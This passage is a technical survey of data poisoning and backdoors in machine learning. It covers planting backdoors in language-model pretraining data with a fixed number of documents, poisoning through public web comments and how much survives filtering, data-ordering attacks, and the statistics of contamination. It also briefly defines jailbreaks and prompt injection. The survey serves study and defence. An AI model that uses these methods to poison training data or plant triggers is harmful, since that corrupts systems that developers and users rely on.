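# Data poisoning, backdoors and sampling sensitivity in machine-learning training

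## How a model depends on the data it is trained on

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A training algorithm derives the rules of a modern spam filter, for instance, from mail that people have already sorted, so different mail can produce different rules. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this dependence by adding, changing or removing training data to change the trained model's behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a phrase in a prompt or a small patch in a photograph. The same dependence can cause harm without an attacker, because the examples a developer happens to collect are one of many possible samples and may be unrepresentative.

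A spam filter that retrains every night on the day's mail counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, then scores new mail by those counts. Anyone who can send an email can therefore add to its training data. If a spammer sends messages full of words common in business letters, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam, the counts for those words shift overnight and the filter blocks real letters the next morning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that an attacker who supplies only 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter useless, and that a more focused attack can stop a victim from receiving specific emails. Conversely, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes campaigns from around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's filter to let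 later malicious mail through.

### From the web page to the finished model

Training a large model involves more stages than training a spam filter, and data can affect the result at each one. The first stage is data collection, which developers automated and outsourced as datasets grew. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) traces the security problem to the loss of trustworthy human supervision that followed.

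Labels may come from paid annotators, users or other software. For example, antivirus signatures supply the labels for malware classifiers, whose training files can be submitted by anyone through a threat-intelligence platform. A language model needs no separate labels in pretraining, its first and largest training stage. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so the person who writes the text also determines the correct predictions.

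Filtering then removes most of the collected text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would get through. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming live sites, they simulated the attack by replacing real comments with planted ones in the stored pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses then passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of all pages would contain planted text and pass every filter.

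The filters removed about 19 of every 20 poisoned pages, but for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with natural comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not find significant.

Training presents the remaining examples to the model in some order. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes a small batch of examples, computes the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the model's error on that batch, makes a small step in that direction and repeats the process with another batch. The theory assumes that the batches are drawn at random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that developers rarely test or enforce this.

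After pretraining, language models go through post-training, which turns them into assistants or agents. Developers fine-tune the model on a small set of good answers, then train it further by reinforcement learning, using people's comparisons between answers. These datasets are far smaller than web text and of higher quality. They may also come from many outside contributors, which gives an attacker another way to insert poisoned data. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the feasibility of infiltrating contractors much less than that of altering web pages.

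### Training as a function

All of this ends in one computation, for which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, offer a compact notation. Take a pool of $n$ possible examples and give each one a weight $w_i$. A weight of zero leaves the example out; a positive weight includes it and scales its influence. The learning algorithm $A$ turns the weights into model parameters, and a measurement $\phi$ turns the parameters into a number of interest, such as the model's loss (its error score) on one test email. Writing the random choices $r$ separately, mainly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, gives

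$$f(w, r) = \phi(A(w, r)).$$

The $r$ matters because the same data can yield different models. Suppose someone tries to predict the outcome from the data alone, with an estimate $\hat f(w)$. Averaged over the random choices, the squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w,r))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}_r[f(w,r)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_r\big[f(w,r)\big].$$

A better estimate reduces the first term, but no knowledge of the data can reduce the second. *Datamodels* (2022) had already treated a model's output as a possibly random function of its training subset, and fitted simple predictors to that function by training on many subsets. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness by fixing $r$, which makes the function deterministic, so any change in the output comes from a change in the data.

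With $r$ fixed, they deleted random 1% subsets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and predicted the retrained model's losses by adding up an estimated influence for each deleted example. Predictions and true losses correlated at 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods, which suggests that small random deletions have nearly additive effects. This is not yet a theory of poisoning, because an attacker's edits are not random and the method applies only to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which many standard ones do not.

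### Redraws, skews and edits

Call the source from which training examples come, real or idealised, the training distribution. The developer intends to train on $n$ examples from it.

A chance redraw gives a different $n$ examples from the same source, such as Tuesday's mail instead of Monday's. Statisticians call the resulting spread in predictions variance, and a larger sample usually reduces it. A skewed sample comes from a different source than the one intended. If the spam filter learns only from users who press the "report spam" button, it learns their mail and habits, and ten times as many reports from the same people will only reproduce the skew more precisely.

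An adversary chooses edits to the training data to do the most damage, rather than sampling them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) formalizes one version of this attack, in which the attacker receives a training set of $n$ examples and changes at most $\varepsilon n$ of them so that the model trained on the result does as badly as possible on fresh data. Results about typical samples offer little assurance here, because the attacker can choose an atypical one.

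These categories describe how a dataset came about, and the data alone may not reveal which one applies. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. The category can be unclear even when the history is known. NIST counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than 24 hours, as the first real-world poisoning attack, but one could equally say it was trained on a very skewed sample of people.

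### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

Poisoning happens before a model is finished, whereas evasion alters the inputs to a finished model without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might misspell a word that filters look for, or someone might add faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. Similar attacks on language models include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read while in use.

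According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only class of attack on classifiers that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, because someone has to present the trigger. With language models, the attacker may be able to rely on ordinary users to do this. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that users who ask about those topics get nothing useful.

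*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction of influence between data and models, which puts jailbreaks in the same class as poisoning. NIST's division by stage is more useful for defending a training set, because a jailbreak can work even on a model trained on clean data.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call indiscriminate poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. A targeted attack aims at one chosen input or a handful of them, such as a single email the attacker wants blocked. A backdoor attack aims at any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

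Indiscriminate attacks are the hardest to carry out because they have to change the model's predictions on much of the data, which requires substantial changes to the model, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains. Targeted attacks need less control over the training set. Deep networks have proved rather resistant to indiscriminate attacks. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, an attack that rewrote 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images cut test accuracy from about 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier method, under the same limits, reduced it by less than one percentage point. The larger drop required an attacker who could compute how each poisoned pixel affects the finished model, and a training procedure adjusted to make that calculation possible. The same images lowered accuracy by about ten points under a standard training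 procedure.

An accuracy drop of that size is also easy to notice. A backdoored model can do well on every ordinary test, so researchers report more than one number for it. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues counted how many responses switched when the trigger was present. They also counted how many correctly stayed in English when the trigger was absent and when a similar-looking phrase replaced it. Without these checks, a model that always answered in German would have an attack success rate of 100% and appear to have a working backdoor.

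### Counting the poison

Poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples or documents. The choice of measure hardly matters for small datasets, but it greatly affects how much effort an attack seems to require for large ones. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, in pretraining datasets of different sizes. The poison rates below are calculated from that token total. The last column gives the number of documents of the same average length that would make up 0.1% of each dataset, a rate assumed in earlier pretraining work.

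| Training tokens | 250 documents as a poison rate | Documents needed for a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.007% | about 3,600 |
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

A larger dataset protects a model from a poisoning attack only if the attack needs a fixed fraction of the data, because the attacker then has to write more text as the dataset grows. If the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, a larger dataset instead makes them harder to find. Only experiments can show which is true of a given attack.

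The poisoning rate for the same attack can also differ widely depending on whether it is measured per document or per token. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so a page counts as one poisoned document even when nearly all its text is clean.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker in this literature can only place a few documents where a crawler might find them. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who posts comments, does not know which pages a developer will collect, and never sees the training code, the dataset or the model's weights. An attack that works under these assumptions is a practical concern for anyone who trains on web text.

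Poisoning is much easier for an attacker who controls the labels. To change the prediction on a chosen input, the attacker can insert several similar examples with the wrong label, which the model then learns. An attacker who doesn't control the labels needs clean-label poison, meaning examples whose labels look correct to a human checker. The spammer's word-stuffed messages are clean-label poison because they really are spam. With images, the attacker typically makes changes too faint to see. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but it is more realistic to assume that the attacker doesn't control the labels, and checking the labels will not expose the poison.

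An attacker can harm a model without altering any training example. Shumailov and colleagues considered an attacker who had compromised the storage system or the data-loading software and could control only the order in which the model saw the examples. Over one pass through the data, the largest part of the parameter change is a sum over batches, which is the same in any order. A smaller correction, proportional to the square of the step size, depends on the order of the batches, and the attacker can exploit it. On CIFAR-10, reordering whole batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping examples across batches did far more damage, and the model's best score was 31% or lower, reached in the first pass, before the attack had begun. Reordering batches barely affected a news-article classifier, so the effect varies by task.

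An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only genuine images, selected so that their combined effect on the parameters resembles that of a poisoned batch. Inspecting every file in the dataset would not reveal the attack. In experiments, the backdoor worked on 91% of triggered inputs when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. The results varied considerably between runs. This version of the attack let images repeat or be left out, so it manipulated sampling as well as order.

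At the far end, the attacker runs the whole training process, as when a company sends its data to an outside firm and gets a model back. The poison count loses its meaning here, because the trainer can use any data at all. One constraint remains: the customer will test the model before accepting it. Cinà and colleagues conclude that attacks on overall accuracy are not feasible in this setting and backdoors are. (An exception to the general run of indiscriminate attacks makes the model slow instead of inaccurate.)

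How much an attacker knows is separate from how much they control. Many experiments assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model and data. This is right for testing a defence, which should work even in the worst case, but the results are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

### Where the defences sit

Before training, a developer can record the data's provenance (where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since), restrict who may change it, and sanitise it by finding suspect examples and removing or rewriting them. NIST reports that sanitisation works better when poisoned examples make up a fairly large part of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

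During training, the developer can limit how much any small group of examples influences the model. One approach is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Some methods of this kind provide a certified radius, the largest number of poisoned examples that provably cannot change a prediction.

After training, defenders can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger, repair the parameters, or screen incoming inputs. A customer who outsourced the training and cannot trust the trainer has only these options, because cleaning the original dataset does not stop the trainer from using other data. If a poisoned model misbehaves after deployment, investigators can sometimes trace the fault to the training examples responsible, if those examples were kept.

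## 1964–2002: The statistics of contaminated and resampled data

Decades before anyone attacked a spam filter, statisticians were measuring how much a few wrong values can change a result. They were concerned with careless mistakes, such as slipped decimal points, copying errors or a measurement from the wrong patient. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered error rates from several fields: about 10% wild values in typical engineering data, 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical data, and 5% certain plus 2% suspected errors in readings of seismograms. Hampel concluded that 5–10% of values were usually wrong, and warned that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at.

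### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 Peter Huber put the problem in mathematical form. Each data point comes from the distribution

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution the statistician wants to study, often normal, and $Q$ can be any distribution. Each value comes from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from $Q$ otherwise. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called Huber's work the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

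The mean of this mixture is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_P + \varepsilon\mu_Q$, so it differs from the mean of $P$ by $\varepsilon(\mu_Q - \mu_P)$. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) explains that this error is unbounded because $Q$ can lie arbitrarily far from $P$.

The median's error, by contrast, stays bounded until $\varepsilon$ reaches one half. Let $P$ be a standard normal distribution, and let $Q$ put all its values far to the right, which is the worst case. The median of the mixture is the point $t$ with half of all values below it. Those values all come from $P$, so $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(t) = 1/2$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of $P$ below $t$. With 10% contamination $t$ is 0.14 standard deviations, with 25% it is 0.43, and with 40% it is 0.97. Moving $Q$ further to the right does not change these numbers.

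More data doesn't help in either case. A million draws from the 10% mixture give a very precise estimate of its median, but that median is still 0.14 away from the right answer. In this respect, contamination is more like biased sampling than random sampling error. Huber's model is also milder than a real attack would be, because its bad values arrive at random and independently of the good ones, whereas a poisoner may be able to read the dataset before choosing them.

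On clean normal data, the median's variance is about 57% larger than the mean's. Huber proposed a compromise that treats values near the centre as the mean does and limits the influence of any value beyond a chosen distance. Even mild contamination makes such compromises worthwhile. John Tukey had mixed normal data with a small share of values from a normal distribution three times as wide. When that share was 10%, Hampel reports, the mean's efficiency fell to about 70%, which means that a fully efficient estimator could match its precision with 70% of the observations. The efficiency of a mean computed after dropping the top and bottom 6% of values stayed above roughly 95%.

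### Breakdown point and influence function

A classic dataset records how much longer ten patients slept on one drug than on another. The differences in hours, from largest to smallest, are 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Their mean is 1.58 and their median 1.30. Hampel tried ten robust estimators, including the median, and all gave estimates between 1.24 and 1.40, so the single value of 4.6 accounts for most of the gap between the mean and these estimates.

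Suppose someone misplaces a decimal point and enters 46 instead of 4.6. The mean rises to 5.72. If the entry is 460, the mean is 47.12. The median stays at 1.30 in both cases. Replacing any one of the ten values with any number could move the median only as low as 1.25 or as high as 1.35.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of wrong values that can make an estimator completely unreliable. For the mean it is effectively zero, because a single wrong value can do this however large the sample. A mean that drops a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end has a breakdown point of $\alpha$. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest useful value.

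The breakdown point is a crude measure, though. Replacing the four smallest sleep values with enormous ones would move the median from 1.30 to 3.5. The median hasn't broken down, since no replacements for those four values could push it higher, but a doctor relying on it would be badly misled.

Hampel's influence function (he called it the influence curve) describes small contamination more finely. Take an estimator $T$ and a distribution $F$, mix in a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of values located exactly at $x$, and divide the resulting change by that share:

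$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the mean, the numerator is $\varepsilon(x-\mu)$, so the influence is $x - \mu$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. For the median $M$, contamination at a point $x$ above $M$ shifts the halfway point right until the share of $F$ below it is about $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. If $F$ has density $f$, the median moves by about $\varepsilon/(2f(M))$. The influence is therefore $1/(2f(M))$ for any $x$ above the median and $-1/(2f(M))$ for any $x$ below it. For a standard normal distribution, its magnitude is about 1.25 whether the bad value is 3 or 3 million. Adding one value to a sample of $n$ moves the estimate by roughly the influence divided by $n$.

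Many practitioners threw out the outliers and averaged the rest. Hampel describes simulations in which such rejection rules did about as well as nearly any other method when the bad values lay far from the good ones. They did considerably worse when the distribution had somewhat more mass in its flanks, where good and bad values are hard to tell apart. A poisoner who knows the cut-off would target that region, so data sanitisation faces a problem that statisticians already knew.

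Robust methods can also discard important, valid data. Hampel gives the example of income, where a few very large values are real and contribute heavily to the average, so a procedure that discounts them will estimate the wrong quantity.

### Two hypotheses, one dataset

A similar limit applies to classifiers, which are more complicated than averages. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires an algorithm to find a hidden rule from examples. With high probability, its hypothesis must have an error below a chosen target (written $\varepsilon$ from here on), whatever distribution the examples come from. A year later Valiant added malicious errors. Each time the algorithm requests an example, an adversary supplies it with probability $\eta$. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distributions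 and the algorithm's internal state.

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, for almost any interesting class of rules, no algorithm can reach a target error of $\varepsilon$ if the malicious share of its training examples is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or more. A target error of 10% therefore requires a malicious share below 9.1%, and a target of 1% requires one below 0.99%.

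Their proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. In terms of a spam filter, imagine two candidate rules that both classify pill advertisements as spam and personal letters as legitimate. Under rule A, invoices are spam and coupons are legitimate. Under rule B, coupons are spam and invoices are legitimate. Whichever of the two is the spam makes up 10% of all spam, and the other makes up 10% of legitimate mail. The adversary adds coupons to the spam examples if rule A is true, and invoices if rule B is true. Out of 110 examples labelled spam, the algorithm would then receive, on average:

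| Labelled spam | If rule A is true | If rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pill advertisements | 90 genuine | 90 genuine |
| Invoices | 10 genuine | 10 planted |
| Coupons | 10 planted | 10 genuine |

Likewise, the examples labelled legitimate are 90 letters, 10 invoices and 10 coupons under either rule. The algorithm receives no information about which rule is true. It misses 10% of spam if it treats invoices as legitimate and rule A holds, and it blocks 10% of legitimate mail if it treats them as spam and rule B holds. Neither result meets the target of an error below 10%, and guessing at random fails half the time.

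The adversary supplied 10 of the 110 examples, or one eleventh. In general the genuine rare messages make up a share $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ of the examples and the planted ones a share $\eta$. The two situations look identical when these are equal:

$$\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

An adversary with a larger share can produce the same data by supplying honest examples part of the time.

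A bigger sample cannot separate two identical distributions, so the limit holds at every sample size. Below the limit, an algorithm needs more examples as the malicious share approaches it. If the share is lower than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ by a margin $\Delta$, *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how rich the class of rules is.

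Random errors are far easier to tolerate than deliberate ones. If every label has the same independent chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, the correct label remains the more common one for each kind of message, and a learner can identify it given enough examples. A filter might therefore tolerate 30% careless labelling but fail at 10% deliberate falsification. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still distinguishes "benign" from "adversarial" noise in this way, with random label flips as the standard benign case.

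Kearns and Li also showed that their limit is about right. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample reaches the target error whenever $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, although finding that rule may take impractically long. Training on only one class sharply lowers the tolerable share of corrupted examples. For rules that require some set of yes-or-no features to all be true, an algorithm that receives only positive examples cannot tolerate a share of $\varepsilon/(n-1)$ or more, where $n$ is the number of features. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, this limit is about 0.1%.

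The proof relies on an unfavorable distribution, and real mail may be easier to learn from. But the model can miss backdoors, because it measures error on messages drawn from the true distribution. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary mail adds nothing to that error, so an algorithm could learn one and still meet every requirement Kearns and Li set.

### Averaging over training sets

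Even without contamination, randomly drawing a new training set changes the model. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) separated the error this causes from other kinds of error.

Let $D$ be a training set of fixed size, $f(x;D)$ the prediction for an input $x$ after training on $D$, and $y$ a fresh response at $x$. Write $g(x)$ for the true average response there and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of responses around it. Finally, let $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_D[f(x;D)]$ be the prediction averaged over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The error then splits into three parts:

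$$y - f(x;D) = \big(y - g(x)\big) + \big(g(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - f(x;D)\big).$$

Square this and average over both $y$ and $D$. The cross terms vanish, because the first part averages to zero and is independent of the training set, the last part averages to zero over training sets, and the middle part is a constant. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x;D))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(g(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

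The similar formula for $f(w,r)$ in the previous section held the data fixed and averaged over the random choices made during training. Here the training set is redrawn each time, so bias and variance are properties of a learning method and a data source, and we cannot determine them from a single trained model.

A method that always gives the same answer has no variance and probably a large bias, while one that reproduces every training label exactly has little bias near those points but has all of their noise. Nearest-neighbour regression can be adjusted between these extremes with one setting, $k$. It predicts the response at $x$ by averaging the labels of the $k$ closest training inputs. If the inputs are fixed and the labels have independent noise with variance 4, the prediction has variance $4/k$, which is 4 for $k=1$ and 0.16 for $k=25$.

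The same averaging also reduces the effect of a falsified label. If an attacker raises one neighbour's label by 10, the prediction rises by 10 with $k=1$ and by 0.4 with $k=25$.

The cost is bias, because a larger $k$ brings in points further away, where the true response may be different. Suppose the true response is $g(x) = 5x^2$, the inputs lie 0.1 apart, and the prediction is for the bottom of the valley at $x=0$:

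| $k$ | Variance | Squared bias | Sum | Shift from one label falsified by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 6.76 | 6.92 | 0.4 |

With $k=25$ the prediction varies least and is the hardest to move with one false label, but it is the least accurate on clean data. If the valley were shallower, say $g(x) = x^2$, the squared bias at $k=25$ would be only 0.27, and $k=25$ would be clearly more accurate than $k=1$.

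Geman and colleagues concluded that a flexible neural network would need a prohibitively large training set to bring its variance down, so difficult tasks would require carefully designed biases. The results were more complicated than a simple trade-off between bias and variance, both in their own experiments with handwritten digits and in later work on much larger networks.

### Bagging

The decomposition suggests reducing variance by training on many independent datasets and averaging the predictions. Averaging over all possible training sets would remove the variance term and leave bias and noise unchanged. Most people have only one dataset, so Breiman (1996) simulated the extra datasets in *Bagging Predictors* by drawing $n$ examples with replacement from the original $n$, training a model on each such "bootstrap" sample, and averaging the predictions or taking a vote.

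Breiman tested this on decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no splits and can change a lot when the data changes slightly. Bagging cut their classification errors by 6% to 77%, depending on the dataset, and the squared error of regression trees by 21% to 46%. On one simulated task, the error rate fell from 29.1% to 19.3%, where the lowest possible rate was 14%. Ten bootstrap samples gave most of that improvement, and going from 50 to 100 gave no further improvement.

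Nearest-neighbour classifiers had the same error rates on six datasets, to the decimal place, with and without bagging. A bootstrap sample has about a 63% chance of including any given example, so an input's nearest neighbour appears in most of the samples and its label wins the vote. Breiman therefore called nearest-neighbour methods stable, even though with $k=1$ they have high variance in Geman's sense. Resampling the same labels mostly returns the same neighbour, so it does not introduce the new noise that a fresh draw from the source would.

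By the same arithmetic, bagging does little to keep poison out. If the nearest neighbour is the poisoned example, it too is present in 63% of the samples. In the regression example with $k=1$, a label falsified by 10 would still move the bagged prediction by about 6.3. The chance that a bootstrap sample contains none of $m$ poisoned examples is about $e^{-m}$, or 37% for one example and 0.7% for five, so with several poisoned examples almost every model trains on at least one. Later defences that rely on voting split the data so that each example is used to train only a few of the models.

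Voting can even increase the harm from poisoning. Breiman considers an input whose true class is 1 in 90% of cases, and for which a single model predicts class 1 on 60% of possible training sets. A single model is right 58% of the time, and the vote is right 90% of the time. Suppose poisoning lowers that 60% to 40%. A single model would then be right 42% of the time, but the vote would produce the less likely class and be right only 10% of the time.

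### Uniform stability

Variance describes what typically happens when the data changes. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used a much stricter condition. An algorithm $A$ has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one example from any training set $S$ changes the loss on any test example $z$ by at most $\beta$:

$$\big|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S\setminus i}, z)\big| \le \beta \quad \text{for all } S,\ i,\ z.$$

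Replacing an example amounts to removing the old one and adding a new one. Each of those steps changes the loss by at most $\beta$, so a replacement changes it by at most $2\beta$. To replace $m$ examples, swap them one at a time and pass through the training sets $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_m$. By the triangle inequality the changes add up to no more than

$$\big|\ell(A_{S_0}, z) - \ell(A_{S_m}, z)\big| \le \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|\ell(A_{S_{j-1}}, z) - \ell(A_{S_j}, z)\big| \le 2m\beta.$$

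It makes no difference who chose the replacements or why, provided they are inputs and labels of the kind the condition covers.

Bousquet and Elisseeff had a different purpose in mind. They wanted to know when a model's error on its own training data is a fair guide to its error on new data. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error $R$ and the training error $R_{\text{emp}}$ satisfy

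$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is useful when $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. It assumes that all $n$ examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be tested. A poisoner violates this assumption, but the $2m\beta$ limit does not depend on it.

Some common methods do have a $\beta$ of that size. A regularised learner minimises its average training loss plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared size of the model. For a broad family of these, including support vector machines (a popular type of classifier at the time), Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that $\beta \le L^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$. Here $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the inputs. Substituting this into the limit for $m$ replacements gives

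$$2m\beta \le \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{L^2\kappa^2}{\lambda}.$$

So for these learners the guarantee depends on the poison rate, $m/n$. With $L = \kappa = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an attacker who replaces 100 of 10,000 examples can change the loss on any input by at most 0.1. If the attacker replaces 100 of a million, the limit is 0.001. The limit shrinks this way only if the developer keeps $\lambda$ fixed, and people often lower it as their datasets grow. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the limit for 100 in 10,000 is 10, which is useless if ordinary losses are around 1. A large $\lambda$ makes the learner more stable by forcing the model to be simple, but it also increases bias.

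In classification, a label either flips or stays the same, so a loss that counts only right and wrong answers can only have a $\beta$ of 0 or 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore worked with the numerical score whose sign determines the class. For a support vector machine with the first set of numbers above, 100 replacements can move any score by at most 0.1, so a message that scores more than 0.1 away from zero keeps its class whichever replacements the attacker chooses.

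### Where low variance gives no protection

Stability and variance are connected, and the connection runs in one direction. Let $F(D)$ be a prediction, and let $D^{(i)}$ be the training set after a fresh draw from the same source has replaced example $i$. An inequality due to J. Michael Steele, which Bousquet and Elisseeff use as a tool, is

$$\mathrm{Var}[F(D)] \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(D) - F(D^{(i)})\big)^2\Big].$$

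If no replacement can move $F$ by more than $c$, the variance is at most $nc^2/2$, so a small worst-case change guarantees a small variance. The reverse doesn't follow, because the right-hand side averages over fresh draws from the source, and an attacker's example isn't drawn from the source.

A mean can vary little from sample to sample and still be very sensitive to one corrupted value. The mean of a million values with variance 4 has a variance of 0.000004 and a standard deviation of 0.002, so redrawing the whole sample would hardly change it. Yet raising a single value by 10 million moves the mean by 10, or 5,000 standard deviations. If the values are normally distributed, their median has a higher variance than the mean, but the same corruption barely moves it.

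Variance is an average over random redraws of the data, whereas a poisoning attacker picks the most damaging change. Nearest-neighbour regression with $k=25$ looked resistant only because the attacker could falsify a label by at most 10. If the attacker can falsify a label by 250, the prediction again moves by 10, as it did with $k=1$. Regularised learners have the same weakness. For least-squares regression with labels between 0 and $B$, Bousquet and Elisseeff's upper bound on $\beta$ grows with $B^2$, so allowing labels a hundred times larger makes the guarantee ten thousand times weaker. Developers can restore some protection by clipping labels to a plausible range or by predicting the median of the 25 neighbours' labels. With the median, an attacker must falsify 13 labels to move the prediction arbitrarily far.

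Even with bounded labels, a method that is stable on average can be vulnerable at a particular input. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that removing a given example from a training set of $n$ examples changes a $k$-nearest-neighbour classification of a random input with probability at most $k/n$, which is one in a million for $k=1$ and a million examples. But the answer may change completely for an input whose nearest neighbour was the removed example, and a targeted attacker cares only about that input. An attacker who can add examples has an even easier task. For $k=25$, placing 25 examples closer to the chosen input than any genuine example determines the prediction, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion.

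## 2004–2017: Attacks on spam filters and other small models

By August 2003, Bayesian spam filters, which score mail by word counts, were common enough that spammers were designing messages to get past them, as Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good*. John Graham-Cumming, of the open-source filter project POPFile, tested two ways of doing this and presented the results at MIT in 2004. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts that the first method, padding spam with random words, got only 0.04% of the messages through. For the second, Graham-Cumming sent one user 10,000 spam messages padded with random words, each with a remote image that showed if the message had arrived, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to find a small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter. Blocking remote images defeats this attack.

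People called these tricks "Bayesian poisoning", but neither depended on changing the filter. Graham-Cumming later tried an attack that changed what the filter learned. A filter of this kind may estimate how typical a word is of spam by the fraction of spam messages that contain it. If 300 of 3,000 spam messages mention mortgages, the estimate is 10%. Adding 27,000 spam messages, each containing one meaningless word, would reduce it to 1% and lower the estimates for all other spam words by the same factor. The test filter retrained on its own decisions, so it learned from the planted messages automatically. Its detection rate fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, but this took 341,700 planted messages, about 97% of all the mail in the test. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

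In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues distinguished two kinds of attack that had previously shared a name. A causative attack, such as poisoning, alters training through the training data. An exploratory attack, such as Graham-Cumming's remote images, only probes or exploits the trained model. The taxonomy also separates targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and integrity attacks, which let harmful inputs through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Most spammers wanted integrity failures, but availability turned out to be much easier to attack.

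### Flooding a filter with ordinary words

SpamBayes, the filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked in 2008, scores each word $w$ by comparing its frequency in spam with its frequency in legitimate mail:

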